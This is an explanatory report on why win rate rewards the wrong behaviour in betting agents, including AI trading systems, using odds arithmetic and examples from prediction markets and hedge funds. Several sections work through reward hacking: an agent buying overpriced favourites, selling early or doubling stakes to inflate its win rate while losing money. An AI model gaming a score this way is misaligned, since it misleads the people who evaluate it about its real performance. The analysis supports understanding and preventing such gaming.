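# Why win rate rewards the wrong behaviour in agents that place bets

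## How a bet is priced and what win rate counts

Win rate is the share of an agent's settled bets that made money, whatever the size of the gains and losses. It is easy to compute and understand, but it leaves out what the bets cost. An agent can win nineteen bets in twenty and still lose money if the one loss is bigger than the nineteen gains combined. When win rate is the target, the agent has an incentive to buy heavy favourites at any price, close winning positions early, or take on a small chance of a very large loss, because each of these can raise its score.

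"Agent" here means anything that chooses bets and is judged by a score, such as a person whose employer pays by results, a trading program that its owner keeps or switches off according to its record, or an AI system. A developer may train an AI system on the score, so that each result adjusts its later behaviour. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model this way, rewarding it for the quality of its probabilities on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Someone may also run several finished systems and prefer the one with the best score. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started six language models with $10,000 each, let them trade on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a federally licensed American market, and compared the results. The incentive can work even if no agent wants a high win rate, as long as behaviour that scores well is kept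 and behaviour that scores badly is dropped.

### Contracts, odds and probabilities

The simplest bet to analyse is a contract that pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Two people with opposite views put up the dollar between them. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* explains that if one pays 60 cents for Yes, the other pays 40 cents for No. At settlement, when the exchange pays out on the result, whoever was right receives the whole dollar.

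Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet pays back for each dollar staked, including the stake, so a contract at price q (in dollars) has decimal odds of 1/q. A contract at 80 cents has odds of 1/0.80 = 1.25, so a winning $1 bet returns $1.25, a profit of 25 cents. A British bookmaker would write the same odds as 1/4, and an American one would write −400, meaning that a bettor must risk $400 to make $100. Karl Whelan's lecture *Basics of Betting Markets* (2026) explains all three systems. The later sections use only decimal odds and contract prices.

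The price also roughly equals the probability that traders assign to the event. If most traders thought an event was more than 80% likely, more of them would want to buy at 80 cents than sell, and the price would rise until the two sides balanced. *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) makes this point with a simple model in which the balancing price equals the median trader's belief.

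A contract's price only roughly gives the market's probability, because a live market usually has more than one price. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a Kalshi market on American inflation in April 2025. Six days before the announcement, a buyer could pay 32 cents for a Yes contract on monthly inflation above 0.3%, or 72 cents for the opposite No contract. Buying both would have cost $1.04 for a guaranteed $1. The highest offer to buy Yes was 28 cents and the lowest offer to sell it was 32 cents, so the market's probability was somewhere between 28% and 32%. The trader who posts an offer and waits is the maker, and the trader who accepts a posted offer is the taker. The taker gets the bet immediately but at a worse price, while the maker may never find anyone to trade with.

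A favourite is an outcome that bettors consider likely, so it has a high price and short odds, while a longshot is an unlikely outcome with a low price and long odds. A Yes contract at 80 cents is a favourite, and the No contract on the same event, at about 20 cents, is a longshot with odds of 5.

### What the bookmaker and the exchange take

A bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet, so its profit has to come from the odds. If the bookmaker thinks an outcome has probability p, fair decimal odds would be 1/p, which would return an average of one dollar to the bettor for each dollar staked. The bookmaker instead offers (1 − m)/p, where the margin m is the share of each stake it expects to keep.

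Adding the inverses of the odds on all the outcomes reveals the margin. Whelan does this for a baseball game with odds of 2.04 on Toronto and 1.82 on Baltimore. The inverses, 0.49 and 0.55, add up to 1.04, a total called the overround. Since probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, each inverse is divided by the total, which gives probabilities of 47% and 53%. The margin is 1 − 1/1.04, or 3.8%. A bettor on Toronto needs to win 49% of such bets to break even, but the odds suggest that Toronto will win only 47%.

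This calculation assumes that the bookmaker takes the same share from every outcome, which is often untrue. Bets on longshots tend to return less per dollar than bets on favourites, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Where it holds, the calculation overstates the longshot's chances and understates how much bettors lose on average. *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) found that average losses on soccer and tennis bets were consistently higher than the calculation predicts.

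At racetracks with a betting pool, the bettors' stakes set the odds, not a bookmaker. The track collects all the stakes, removes its take and divides the rest among those who backed the winner, so a horse's odds shorten as its share of the stakes grows. *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) gives an example in which bettors stake $1,000 and the track keeps 10%. If $450 of the stakes were on the winning horse, the remaining $900 pays its backers $2 for each dollar they bet. If $600 had been on that horse, each dollar would have returned $1.50.

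An exchange matches bettors with each other and charges a fee. Betfair, a large betting exchange, typically takes about 2% of winnings. For a football match between England and Serbia in November 2025, Whelan puts the effective margin on Betfair at 1.6% after commission, against 4.7% to 8.5% at bookmakers. Kalshi charges the taker 0.07 × q × (1 − q) dollars per contract. *Trading Fees*, a schedule filed with the American regulator, explains this as 7% of the most the buyer could gain, 1 − q, multiplied by the market's probability of gaining it, q. The fee is highest, at 1.75 cents, for a contract priced at 50 cents, and falls as the price approaches zero or one dollar. Makers paid nothing until April 2025, and Kalshi's *Fees* now lists charges for them in some markets. Under the rules in force until 20 November 2026, Polymarket used the same formula for takers, with a rate that ranged from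 zero for geopolitics to 0.07 for cryptocurrency, and charged makers no fee.

Kalshi's fee on a heavy favourite is tiny in cents, but not as a share of what the buyer can gain. The fee divided by the possible gain is 0.07 × q, where q is the price in dollars, so a taker who buys at 96 cents gives up nearly 7% of the gain if the bet wins, and one who buys at 30 cents gives up about 2%.

### Win rate, expected value and the break-even rate

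Suppose an agent buys one contract at price q, and the event's true probability is p. With probability p the agent gains 1 − q. With probability 1 − p it loses q. Its average profit, the expected value of the bet, is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

The cross terms cancel, leaving the true probability minus the price, p − q. Dividing by the stake gives the return per dollar, p/q − 1. For a bet at decimal odds D, the same return is pD − 1. Whelan warns of a common mistake in calculating expected payouts. When asked for the expected payout on a one-euro bet at odds of 5, many students answered 5, which is the payout if the bet wins and ignores that it will probably lose.

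The break-even win rate is the win rate at which a bet neither gains nor loses money on average. For a contract held to settlement, it equals the price plus any fee. Before fees, an agent that pays 80 cents per contract must win more than 80% of the time to make a profit, while one that pays 30 cents must win more than 30%. Win rate therefore can't show whether an agent is profitable unless we also know the prices it paid. An agent that wins 70% of the time loses an average of 10 cents per contract if it buys at 80 cents, but makes 40 cents per contract if it buys at 30.

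Many agents sell their bets before settlement, so the price alone doesn't determine their break-even win rate. If the average winning trade gains G, the average losing trade loses B, and stakes are similar in size, the agent breaks even at a win rate of B/(G + B). For a contract bought at 96 cents and held to settlement, G is 4 cents and B is 96 cents, so the break-even rate is 96%, which matches the price. For an agent that sells early, G and B depend on when it sells, which is partly its own choice.

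These early sales also count as bets won or lost. Zhang and colleagues define win rate as the percentage of closed trades that were profitable. A trade can close at settlement or earlier, when the agent buys the opposite side and the two positions cancel. A contract bought at 96 cents and sold at 97 is a win, and so is one bought at 4 cents that pays a dollar. They note that the measure "does not account for position sizing or risk", so they report it as a secondary statistic and rank their models by account value, which is the cash in hand plus what the open positions would fetch if sold at once.

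### Contracts F and L

The rest of this report uses two invented contracts as examples. Contract F, a heavy favourite at a slightly bad price, costs 96 cents and wins 95% of the time. Contract L, a longshot at a good price, costs 30 cents and wins 36% of the time.

| | Contract F | Contract L |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 96 cents | 30 cents |
| Decimal odds | 1.04 | 3.33 |
| True probability of winning | 95% | 36% |
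| Gain if it wins | 4 cents | 70 cents |
| Loss if it loses | 96 cents | 30 cents |
| Break-even win rate, before fees | 96% | 30% |
| Expected value per contract | −1 cent | +6 cents |
| Return per dollar | −1.04% | +20% |

Over a hundred separate bets on contracts like F, an agent can expect 95 wins that earn $3.80 in total and five losses that total $4.80, for a net loss of $1. Over a hundred bets on contracts like L, it can expect 36 wins that earn $25.20 and 64 losses that total $19.20, for a net gain of $6. Ranking the contracts by win rate favours F, 95% to 36%, even though L has the higher expected value and the agent should not buy F at all.

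L still has a higher expected result than F after fees. On an order of 100 contracts, Kalshi's formula gives a taker's fee of 27 cents for F, after rounding up, and $1.47 for L. The expected results are then a loss of $1.27 for F and a gain of $4.53 for L. To keep the arithmetic simple, F and L have no fees from here on unless stated otherwise.

A cautious agent could reasonably prefer a favourite to a longshot with the same or even a somewhat higher expected return, because the favourite's results vary less. By Whelan's formula, the variance of the payout on a one-dollar bet at fair odds is 1/p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. This is 1 for an even chance and 9 for a chance of one in ten. But steadiness doesn't justify choosing F, because F has a negative expected return and an agent can get steadier results by not betting.

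The numbers also depend on knowing the true probability, which no real agent does. An agent has to estimate p, and the difference between 95% and 96% is very hard to detect in a record of results. F and L are also atypical, because the favourite–longshot bias makes the average favourite a better buy than the average longshot. The pair shows only that the two measures can give different answers about which bet is better, and by how much.

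### Scoring the probabilities themselves

An evaluator can also judge an agent by asking it for probabilities and scoring those instead of its bets. The crude way to score them is to check whether the outcome the agent called most likely happened. This has much the same defect as win rate because, as Ye and colleagues point out, two forecasts can pick the same outcome and give it very different probabilities. An agent that gives contract L a 36% chance and one that gives it a 1% chance both expect it to lose, so they get the same score, but only the first has a reason to buy it at 30 cents.

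A proper scoring rule removes the defect. It gives a forecaster its best average score for reporting the probability it believes, and it is strictly proper if every other report scores worse on average. The oldest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

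Suppose an agent believes the event in Contract L has a 36% chance of happening. If it reports 0.36, it will score (0.36 − 1)² = 0.4096 if the event happens and 0.36² = 0.1296 if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average is 0.2304. If the agent repeats the market's 0.30, its average is 0.2340, which is slightly worse. If it rounds its belief down to zero because the event will probably not happen, the average rises to 0.36. In general, an agent that believes p and reports r has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report does not affect the first term, and the second is smallest when r equals p.

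An agent with good probabilities still has to decide how much to bet. The best-known method is Kelly staking, from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). The agent chooses stakes that maximise the average growth rate of its bankroll, the money it has to bet with. Mathematically, this means maximising the expected logarithm of the bankroll.

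## What an agent that maximises win rate chooses, by derivation

If an agent knows the true probability of every event and tries only to maximise its win rate, we can work out its choices exactly with simple arithmetic. Real agents know less, but these choices show what kind of behaviour scoring by win rate encourages in them.

### Which bets it takes

An agent that maximises profit looks for the contract whose true probability, p, most exceeds its price, q. An agent that maximises win rate looks for the largest p, because q does not appear in its objective. The win-rate agent therefore chooses F over L, even if F costs 99 cents. The price matters only if, together with the fee, it leaves nothing to gain, because a bet that breaks even has not made money.

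Market prices are rough probabilities, so an agent with no forecasting skill can win about 95% of its bets by buying contracts priced at about 95 cents.

Most agents can also decline to bet. If an agent expects to win a share W of its bets, adding a bet with probability p of winning raises that share only if p is above W. The agent therefore drops every bet whose probability of winning is below W. This raises W, which rules out more bets, until only the bet most likely to win is left. If some contract is certain to pay a dollar and costs less than that, the agent buys it and skips every uncertain bet, however profitable. An agent that has won all its bets so far also skips uncertain bets, because they can't raise its win rate and might lower it.

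If the agent added a hundred bets on contracts like L to a hundred on contracts like F, its expected loss of $1 would become an expected gain of $5. But its win rate would fall from 95% to 65.5%, so it refuses the bets on contracts like L.

How many bets the agent skips depends on how the evaluator turns wins into a score, but the agent ignores price under each of the following rules. If a win adds a point and a loss subtracts nothing, the agent takes every bet. If a win adds a point and a loss subtracts one, a bet is worth 2p − 1 points on average, so the agent takes every bet with a win probability above 50% and skips L. If the evaluator requires a minimum number of bets, the agent takes that many, choosing the ones most likely to win.

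### How much it stakes

A $1 bet and a $1,000 bet count the same towards win rate, so the agent is indifferent between them. Something else, such as a default setting or a habit from earlier training, will determine the size of its bets, and maximising win rate will not correct that size if it is reckless.

Suppose the agent puts its whole bankroll on a contract like F every time. Each win adds about 4% to the bankroll, and the first loss takes all of it. The agent is more likely than not to be ruined within 14 bets. On average it wins 19 bets before losing one, which is a win rate of 95%.

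*Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a study of agents that trade on prediction markets, shows how much stakes can matter. It tested several trading rules on the same archive of forecasts. Two made 58 bets each, with $580 staked in total. The rule that staked the same amount on every bet lost 10.7% of the money. The other staked more where the forecast differed more from the market price, and lost 55.5%. Since both rules bet on the same forecasts, their win rates should have been identical. The larger loss also suggests the forecasts were worst where they disagreed most with the market.

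### When it sells and how it recovers losses

An agent that can sell before settlement has a way to raise its win rate on almost any contract. Suppose it buys at 50 cents, sells if the price reaches 55, and otherwise holds until the contract expires worthless. Suppose also that the price is fair, meaning that its average future value always equals its present value, and that it moves without jumps. If h is the chance of reaching 55 cents, the average final value must equal the purchase price:

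55h + 0(1 − h) = 50, so h = 50/55 = 91%.

The agent gains 5 cents ten times out of eleven and loses 50 cents the other time, so its average profit is zero and its win rate is about 91%. Half of all such contracts eventually pay a dollar, and all of those pass 55 cents on the way, which accounts for 50 percentage points of the win rate. The other 41 points come from contracts that touch 55 cents and later fall to zero, which would have been losses if the agent had held them. Win rate covers only closed trades, so a losing contract doesn't count against the agent until it settles.

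The agent can set its win rate by choosing the price at which it sells. Selling at 60 cents gives a win rate of 83%, and selling at 51 cents gives 98%. If the agent instead sells when the price falls to 45 cents and otherwise holds for the full dollar, it wins only 9% of the time. All of these rules have an average profit of zero on the same contract.

Fees make frequent selling expensive. Under Kalshi's formula, a taker would pay 1.75 cents to buy at 50 and 1.73 cents to sell at 55, which cuts the gain on a winning trade from 5 cents to about 1.5. The win rate is still 91%, but the average result is a loss of 3.3 cents per contract. Selling at 51 would no longer count as a win, because the two fees add up to more than the one-cent gain.

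Real prices also jump when news arrives. If the price jumps past 55 cents, the agent sells for more than it planned, and in a fair market it must win less often. In the extreme case, where the price goes straight from 50 cents to zero or a dollar, the win rate is 50%. So this rule's win rate is at most 91%.

An agent's rules for selling also determine the win rate it needs to break even. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) compared four cryptocurrency trading agents, each with its own rules for cutting losses and taking profits. One agent won 42.7% of its trades, gaining 1.67% on an average win and losing 1.20% on an average loss. It needed to win 41.7% to break even, so it made a small profit. Another won 42.5%, gaining 1.14% on an average win and losing 0.92% on an average loss. It needed to win 44.6%, so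 it made a small loss. The company that built the agents produced the study, most of the trades were simulated, and both results are close to zero, but none of this affects the arithmetic of the break-even rates.

Doubling the stake after each loss has a similar effect. The agent bets 1 unit at even money, where a win pays as much as the stake. If it loses, it bets 2, then 4, and so on, and it stops after its first win or its seventh loss. A win at any point recovers all the earlier losses and leaves a profit of 1 unit. Seven losses in a row have a 1 in 128 chance and cost 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 units. So the agent wins 1 unit in 127 sessions out of 128 and loses 127 units in the other, which again averages zero.

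Doubling helps an agent only if its evaluator counts winning sessions, days or months. An evaluator who counted single bets would see a win rate of 50%, because each bet is still an even chance. When the evaluator counts sessions, doubling produces a high win rate even at bad odds. On an American roulette wheel, where red comes up 18 times in 38, 98.9% of these sessions would still win, but the average session would lose 0.43 units.

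If the bets are fair, the chance of winning cannot exceed B/(G + B), where G is the smallest gain from a win and B is the largest possible loss. That limit is 50/55 for the early sale, 127/128 for doubling and 96/100 for the heavy favourite, a fairly priced contract at 96 cents. An agent without any skill can therefore get as close to a 100% win rate as it likes by risking a larger loss for a smaller gain, and that loss may not appear in its record for some time.

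### Win rate as a hackable reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, use the term reward hacking when a program improves its score on a stand-in measure, or proxy, and does worse at what its designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when this is possible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

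J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

F and L satisfy the definition. Let the first reward be 1 for a winning bet and 0 for a losing one, and let the second be the profit. Let π be the policy of buying L and π′ the policy of buying F. Then J₁ is 0.36 for L and 0.95 for F, while J₂ is +6 cents for L and −1 cent for F. With a fixed number of bets, win rate is the total first reward divided by that number, so the same result holds for win rate. If the agent can skip bets, win rate becomes a ratio of two changing counts and no longer fits the definition exactly, but skipping gives the agent another way to raise its win rate while reducing its profit.

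An example in the same paper shows when counting successes is good enough. A robot can clean three rooms, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and gets one point for each room it cleans. The robot's reward and the owner's are unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the third room is worth 3, they become hackable, because the robot gets more points for cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the third alone. Counting wins fails for the same reason when gains and losses differ greatly in size.

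It is easy for a score to be hackable, however. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can mix its actions in any proportions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Suppose an evaluator corrects the score by giving 1 point for buying L, 0 for not betting and −1 for buying F, which ranks the three options correctly. The score is still hackable, because an agent that buys L a quarter of the time and F the rest of the time averages −0.5 points, which is worse than not betting, but an average profit of 0.75 cents, which is better.

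If the agent has only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies usually exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of this theorem that excludes lists whose policies all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation.

Almost every practical measure is hackable, so calling win rate hackable is little criticism on its own. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they are less worried about complicated behaviour that an optimiser is unlikely to find. But buying expensive contracts and selling early are simple behaviours that an agent could easily find.

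Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse's standard too strict. They start from a base policy, which is some ordinary behaviour under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. By their definition, reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

Win rate can fail this test as well. Take a base policy that buys F half the time and L half the time. Over its settled bets, the correlation between winning and profit is 0.72, because every win makes money and every loss loses money. Laidlaw and colleagues define the correlation over situations and actions, so this calculation treats the result of the last bet as part of the situation. The base policy earns an average of 2.5 cents per bet. Optimising win rate moves every purchase to F, which wins more often than L but loses an average of 1 cent per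 bet. The high correlation under the base policy helps explain why win rate looks like a sensible measure.

### Where winning is the right target

If an agent must take every bet, and every bet has the same decimal odds D and stake s, its profit over n bets is ns(WD − 1), where W is its win rate. Profit rises linearly with win rate, so ranking agents by either one gives the same order. At odds of 1.91, for example, any agent that wins more than 52.4% of its bets makes money.

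All the conditions are needed. Suppose an agent can skip bets, and at even money it wins 60% of one type and 55% of another. Both types are profitable, but an agent that maximises win rate will skip the second to keep its win rate at 60%. If stakes vary, two agents can win the same bets and earn very different amounts, as the two rules in *Beyond Forecasting* did.

Winning is also the right target when nothing else counts. In the board game Go, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the program AlphaGo in two stages. It first learned to predict human experts' moves, then played against earlier versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. They describe the second stage as moving the program towards "the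 correct goal of winning games". AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0.

People often explained AlphaGo's style by saying that it would prefer a 90% chance of winning by one point to an 80% chance of winning by ten. Irpan (2016) objected that AlphaGo compares only the probabilities, not the margins. A larger lead matters to AlphaGo only because it makes losing less likely. The betting agent treats F and L the same way, but this is correct in Go, where a win counts the same whatever the margin.

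Maximising win rate leads to some odd play. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, playing the board game Hex. When every available move had an estimated chance of winning above 99%, the program often prolonged the game instead of finishing it. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that programs trained only to win have more serious drawbacks. They choose weaker moves when ahead and play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage.

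Rewarding the margin would create a different problem. A small chance of a huge win could then outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point, as the SAI paper points out. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues tested this in *Leela Zero Score* (2022) by training a Go program on the final score difference on a 9×9 board. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, although it had been clearly ahead in several. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to extend its lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. It was also weaker than a comparable program trained on wins. This was a single training run that stopped improving early, so it doesn't prove that rewarding margin can never work.

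Later programs used adjusted targets. KataGo, the program in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), gets a bonus for a better margin on top of the reward for winning. The bonus levels off, so the program gains little by chasing an unlikely large win. AlphaZero, the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), uses the expected outcome instead of the probability of winning, because chess has draws. A third possible result was enough to make the probability of winning an inadequate target, and a bet can have any number of results, depending on the price and the stake.

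Sometimes money matters only if it reaches a target, as for a gambler who owes a fixed sum tonight and for whom anything less is worthless. Let the goal be 1 and the gambler's money be f, a fraction of it. Each bet pays even money and wins with probability below one half. Dubins and Savage showed that the best strategy is to stake either everything or exactly the amount needed to reach the goal, whichever is smaller. They called this bold play, and Schweinsberg (2018) sets out their result in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*.

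For a gambler with $100 who needs $200, bold play is a single bet of $100. On red at an American roulette wheel, that bet wins 47% of the time. Betting $1 at a time until reaching $200 or zero succeeds only about once in 38,000 attempts, because it takes many more bets and the house has an edge on each one.

The doubling scheme is also bold play. Under bold play, a gambler with 127 units who needs 128 stakes 1 unit, then 2 after a loss, then 4, and so on. In an unfavourable game, no other strategy gives a better chance of gaining that one unit. Doubling is therefore optimal for an agent that must reach 128 units and for which ending with zero is no worse than ending with 127, even though it is foolish for an agent that should be making money.

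Bold play is not always best. Schweinsberg shows that if the casino caps the size of a bet, a slightly smaller stake is better for some caps. When the odds favour the gambler, small stakes are best. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) considers a gambler who has $100, needs $200 and wins each even-money bet 60% of the time. One bold bet succeeds 60% of the time, whereas betting a dollar at a time is almost certain to succeed eventually. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (2026) shows that, in the games it studies, a strategy gives the best chance of never going broke exactly when it gives the best chance of reaching every higher target before ruin.

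Even a gambler with a fixed target should pay attention to price. Suppose someone has $96 and needs $100. Putting all of it on F succeeds 95% of the time. They could instead bet on contracts like L, one at a time, each time staking just enough to reach $100 if the bet wins. The first stake is $1.71, and the money lasts for nine attempts. All nine lose with probability 0.64⁹, or 1.8%, so this plan succeeds more than 98% of the time. L is therefore the better contract for reaching the target, but an agent scored on the win rate of its separate bets would still choose F, because any single bet on L will probably lose.

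### Training on win rate and selecting on it

Training can lead an agent to these behaviours step by step, even if it starts with a very different strategy. An agent that usually sells at 60 cents but sometimes at 58 will win slightly more often at 58, so training will reinforce the lower price. The same process can then lower the price to 55.

The effect of selecting on win rate depends on which agents are available. If an evaluator compares one agent that buys contracts like F with another that buys contracts like L, the first will almost certainly have the higher win rate after a hundred bets each. But if all the candidates buy at similar prices, stake similar amounts and hold to settlement, the agent with the highest win rate will tend to be the best forecaster. Among the four trading agents that Naja and colleagues studied, ranking by win rate gave the same order as ranking by average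 return. Four agents are too few to show that the two rankings usually agree, but they do show that selecting on win rate can pick the agent with the highest average return.

In Leela Zero Score, Pasqualini and colleagues trained each new version on the margin, but kept it only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the previous best version. Selecting on wins did not stop the agents from overreaching, perhaps because every candidate was trained on margin. An evaluator who picks betting agents by profit could have the same problem if developers trained all of them on win rate.

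Repeated selection can have nearly the same effect as training. If an owner keeps the trading programs with the best win rates each month, copies them with small changes and switches off the rest, the surviving programs can shift towards betting on favourites and selling early, though more slowly than they would through training. Experiments with learning agents can test how readily this happens.

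## How a record of small wins conceals a rare large loss

An agent that buys contracts like F can go years before its results show that it bets badly. One 96-cent loss on F cancels 24 wins of 4 cents each. But F wins 95% of the time, so an agent that buys 20 such contracts has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of winning them all. It then has a perfect record and a profit of 80 cents, although 20 such bets lose 20 cents on average. F carries tail risk, the chance of a rare loss large enough to cancel many ordinary gains, and a short record often contains no such loss.

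### How many bets it takes to find out

During the first 24 bets, the agent is ahead until its first loss, then behind. After 100 bets, it is still ahead if it has lost no more than three times, which would be true of about 26% of agents that buy F.

An unbeaten run is weaker evidence than it looks. A contract that wins 96% of the time and only breaks even would produce 20 straight wins in 44% of cases. The run must reach 74 wins before the chance of a break-even contract producing it falls below 5%. An agent that buys F has only a 2% chance of winning 74 times in a row, but an evaluator who compares many agents will tend to pick the luckiest. If ten agents each make 20 separate bets like F, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is unbeaten.

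Longer records usually contain some losses, so the evaluator needs a test that allows for them. Over n independent bets, the observed win rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) around the true rate p. Suppose the evaluator will call F a losing bet only if its win rate is below a cutoff that a break-even contract would fall below 5% of the time (a one-sided significance level of 5%). The evaluator also wants an 80% chance of reaching that verdict when the true rate is 95% (a power of 80%).

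If the observed win rate roughly follows a normal distribution, the 5% significance level puts the cutoff 1.645 standard deviations below 96%. The 80% power puts it 0.842 standard deviations above 95%. The one-point gap between the two rates has to contain both distances:

0.01 = 1.645 × √(0.96 × 0.04/n) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05/n).

The solution is about 2,600 bets. An agent that made one bet a day would need seven years.

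For contract L, the evaluator wants to show that the win rate is above the break-even rate of 30%, and the true rate is 36%:

0.06 = 1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70/n) + 0.842 × √(0.36 × 0.64/n).

This takes about 370 bets, or about a year at one a day. The gap for L is six times as wide, which alone would cut the number of bets by a factor of 36. But single bets on L also vary more between winning and losing, so the number falls only by a factor of about seven.

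Measuring profit instead of win rate would not shorten the wait for F, because the two contain the same information when prices and stakes are equal.

### When bets lose together

These numbers are for bets that win or lose independently of each other. Suppose instead that an agent buys 20 contracts like F every day, and all 20 depend on the same event, so they win or lose together. The average loss is still 20 cents a day, but 95% of days now pass without a loss, compared with 36% if the contracts were independent.

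After 20 such days, the agent has a 36% chance of having won 400 bets in a row. Those 400 wins are no stronger evidence of skill than 20 independent wins. An evaluator who assumed that all 400 bets were independent would calculate the chance of that record as about one in 800 million and be certain that the agent was skilled.

Correlation also makes a large one-day loss more likely. If the agent splits its whole bankroll equally among 20 independent contracts, it will lose more than a quarter of the money about once in 3,000 days. If the contracts all win or lose together, it will lose everything on one day in 20.

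Most related bets are only partly correlated. If the agent makes m bets a day and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of its win rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent bets. With 20 bets a day, a correlation of 0.1 makes this factor 2.9. The evaluator then needs about 7,400 bets on F instead of 2,600.

The correlation may itself be invisible in past results. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, shows this with a model of investment funds that have no exposure to the general market. In simplified form, a fund's return in each period is

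R = α + ε + I × Z,

where α is the fund's average ordinary return and ε is random variation that affects only that fund. Z is a shock common to all funds, and I is 1 in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Lo supposes that catastrophes occur in one period in a thousand, and that Z has ten times the variance of ε. Two funds then have a correlation of zero in ordinary periods and about 0.91 in a catastrophe. Over all periods together, their correlation is less than 0.01, so an analyst would probably conclude that they were unrelated. Lo's real example is Russia's default in the summer of 1998, when many correlations between investments jumped from around zero to nearly one.

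A buyer of contracts like F could have the same problem. Suppose that on one day in 50, on average, a common shock makes all 20 of the day's contracts lose, and that on every other day each contract loses independently with probability 3.06%. Each contract's overall chance of losing is still 5%. Until the first shock, though, the agent wins about 97% of its bets and averages a gain of 19 cents a day. More data from this quiet period will only make the evaluator more confident that the agent is profitable. The shock then costs $19.20, about 100 days of gains.

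### A simulated fund that sold insurance

Buying F for 96 cents is equivalent to selling the opposite contract for 4 cents. That contract is a kind of insurance, which pays its buyer a dollar if the unlikely event happens. Funds can sell similar insurance against a fall in the stock market by selling put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, called the strike, so a put on a share index pays out if the index falls below the strike.

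Lo invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how a track record of small wins can conceal the risk of a rare large loss. Each month the fund sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with strikes about 7% below the index and expiry within three months. The fund started with $10 million, and Lo calculated its results from actual market prices between January 1992 and December 1999.

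In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 contracts of 360-strike puts at $4.625 per unit of the index. Each contract covered 100 units. By mid-January the index had risen to 419 and the same puts cost $1.125, so the fund had made $805,000, or 8.1%. It lost money when the price of its puts rose. In October 1992 they went from $5.375 to $7, and the fund lost $385,000, or 2.8%.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
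|---|---|---|
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund's monthly win rate was 94%, against 62.5% for the index. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of returns, was nearly twice the index's. Investors use this ratio to adjust returns for risk, but an evaluator who used it instead of win rate would still have preferred the fund. The standard deviation does not distinguish ordinary variation from rare disasters, and it can stay low until a disaster occurs.

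The simulated fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, but gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. No fall in those eight years was bad enough to destroy it, so the simulation does not show that selling puts loses money. Lo shows that a simple rule that needs no forecasting could produce a record most managers would envy. Few investors would pay a hedge fund's fees for that rule if they knew what it was.

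A longer record helps little if the feared event is rare. Lo calculates that estimating the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years, with a standard error of one percentage point, would take 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² = 475 years. Comparing more funds makes the problem worse. If five funds have no skill, and therefore true Sharpe ratios of zero, the best of them will still show a ratio of 1.16 on average under Lo's assumptions. The best of 30 will show an average ratio of 2.04, slightly higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners.

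Even a full list of trades may not reveal the risk. Lo's second invented fund holds shares in 500 companies and sells no options. It buys more of a stock when the price falls and sells when it rises. In one example, it increases its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013 as the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50. These trades reproduce the results of selling a two-year put on 10 million shares, though they look like bargain hunting.

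An agent that buys contracts and holds them to settlement is easier to check, because it can lose no more than the price it paid for each contract. The evaluator still has to work out which contracts could lose together. If the agent sells early, the evaluator also has to know its rule for selling.

### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

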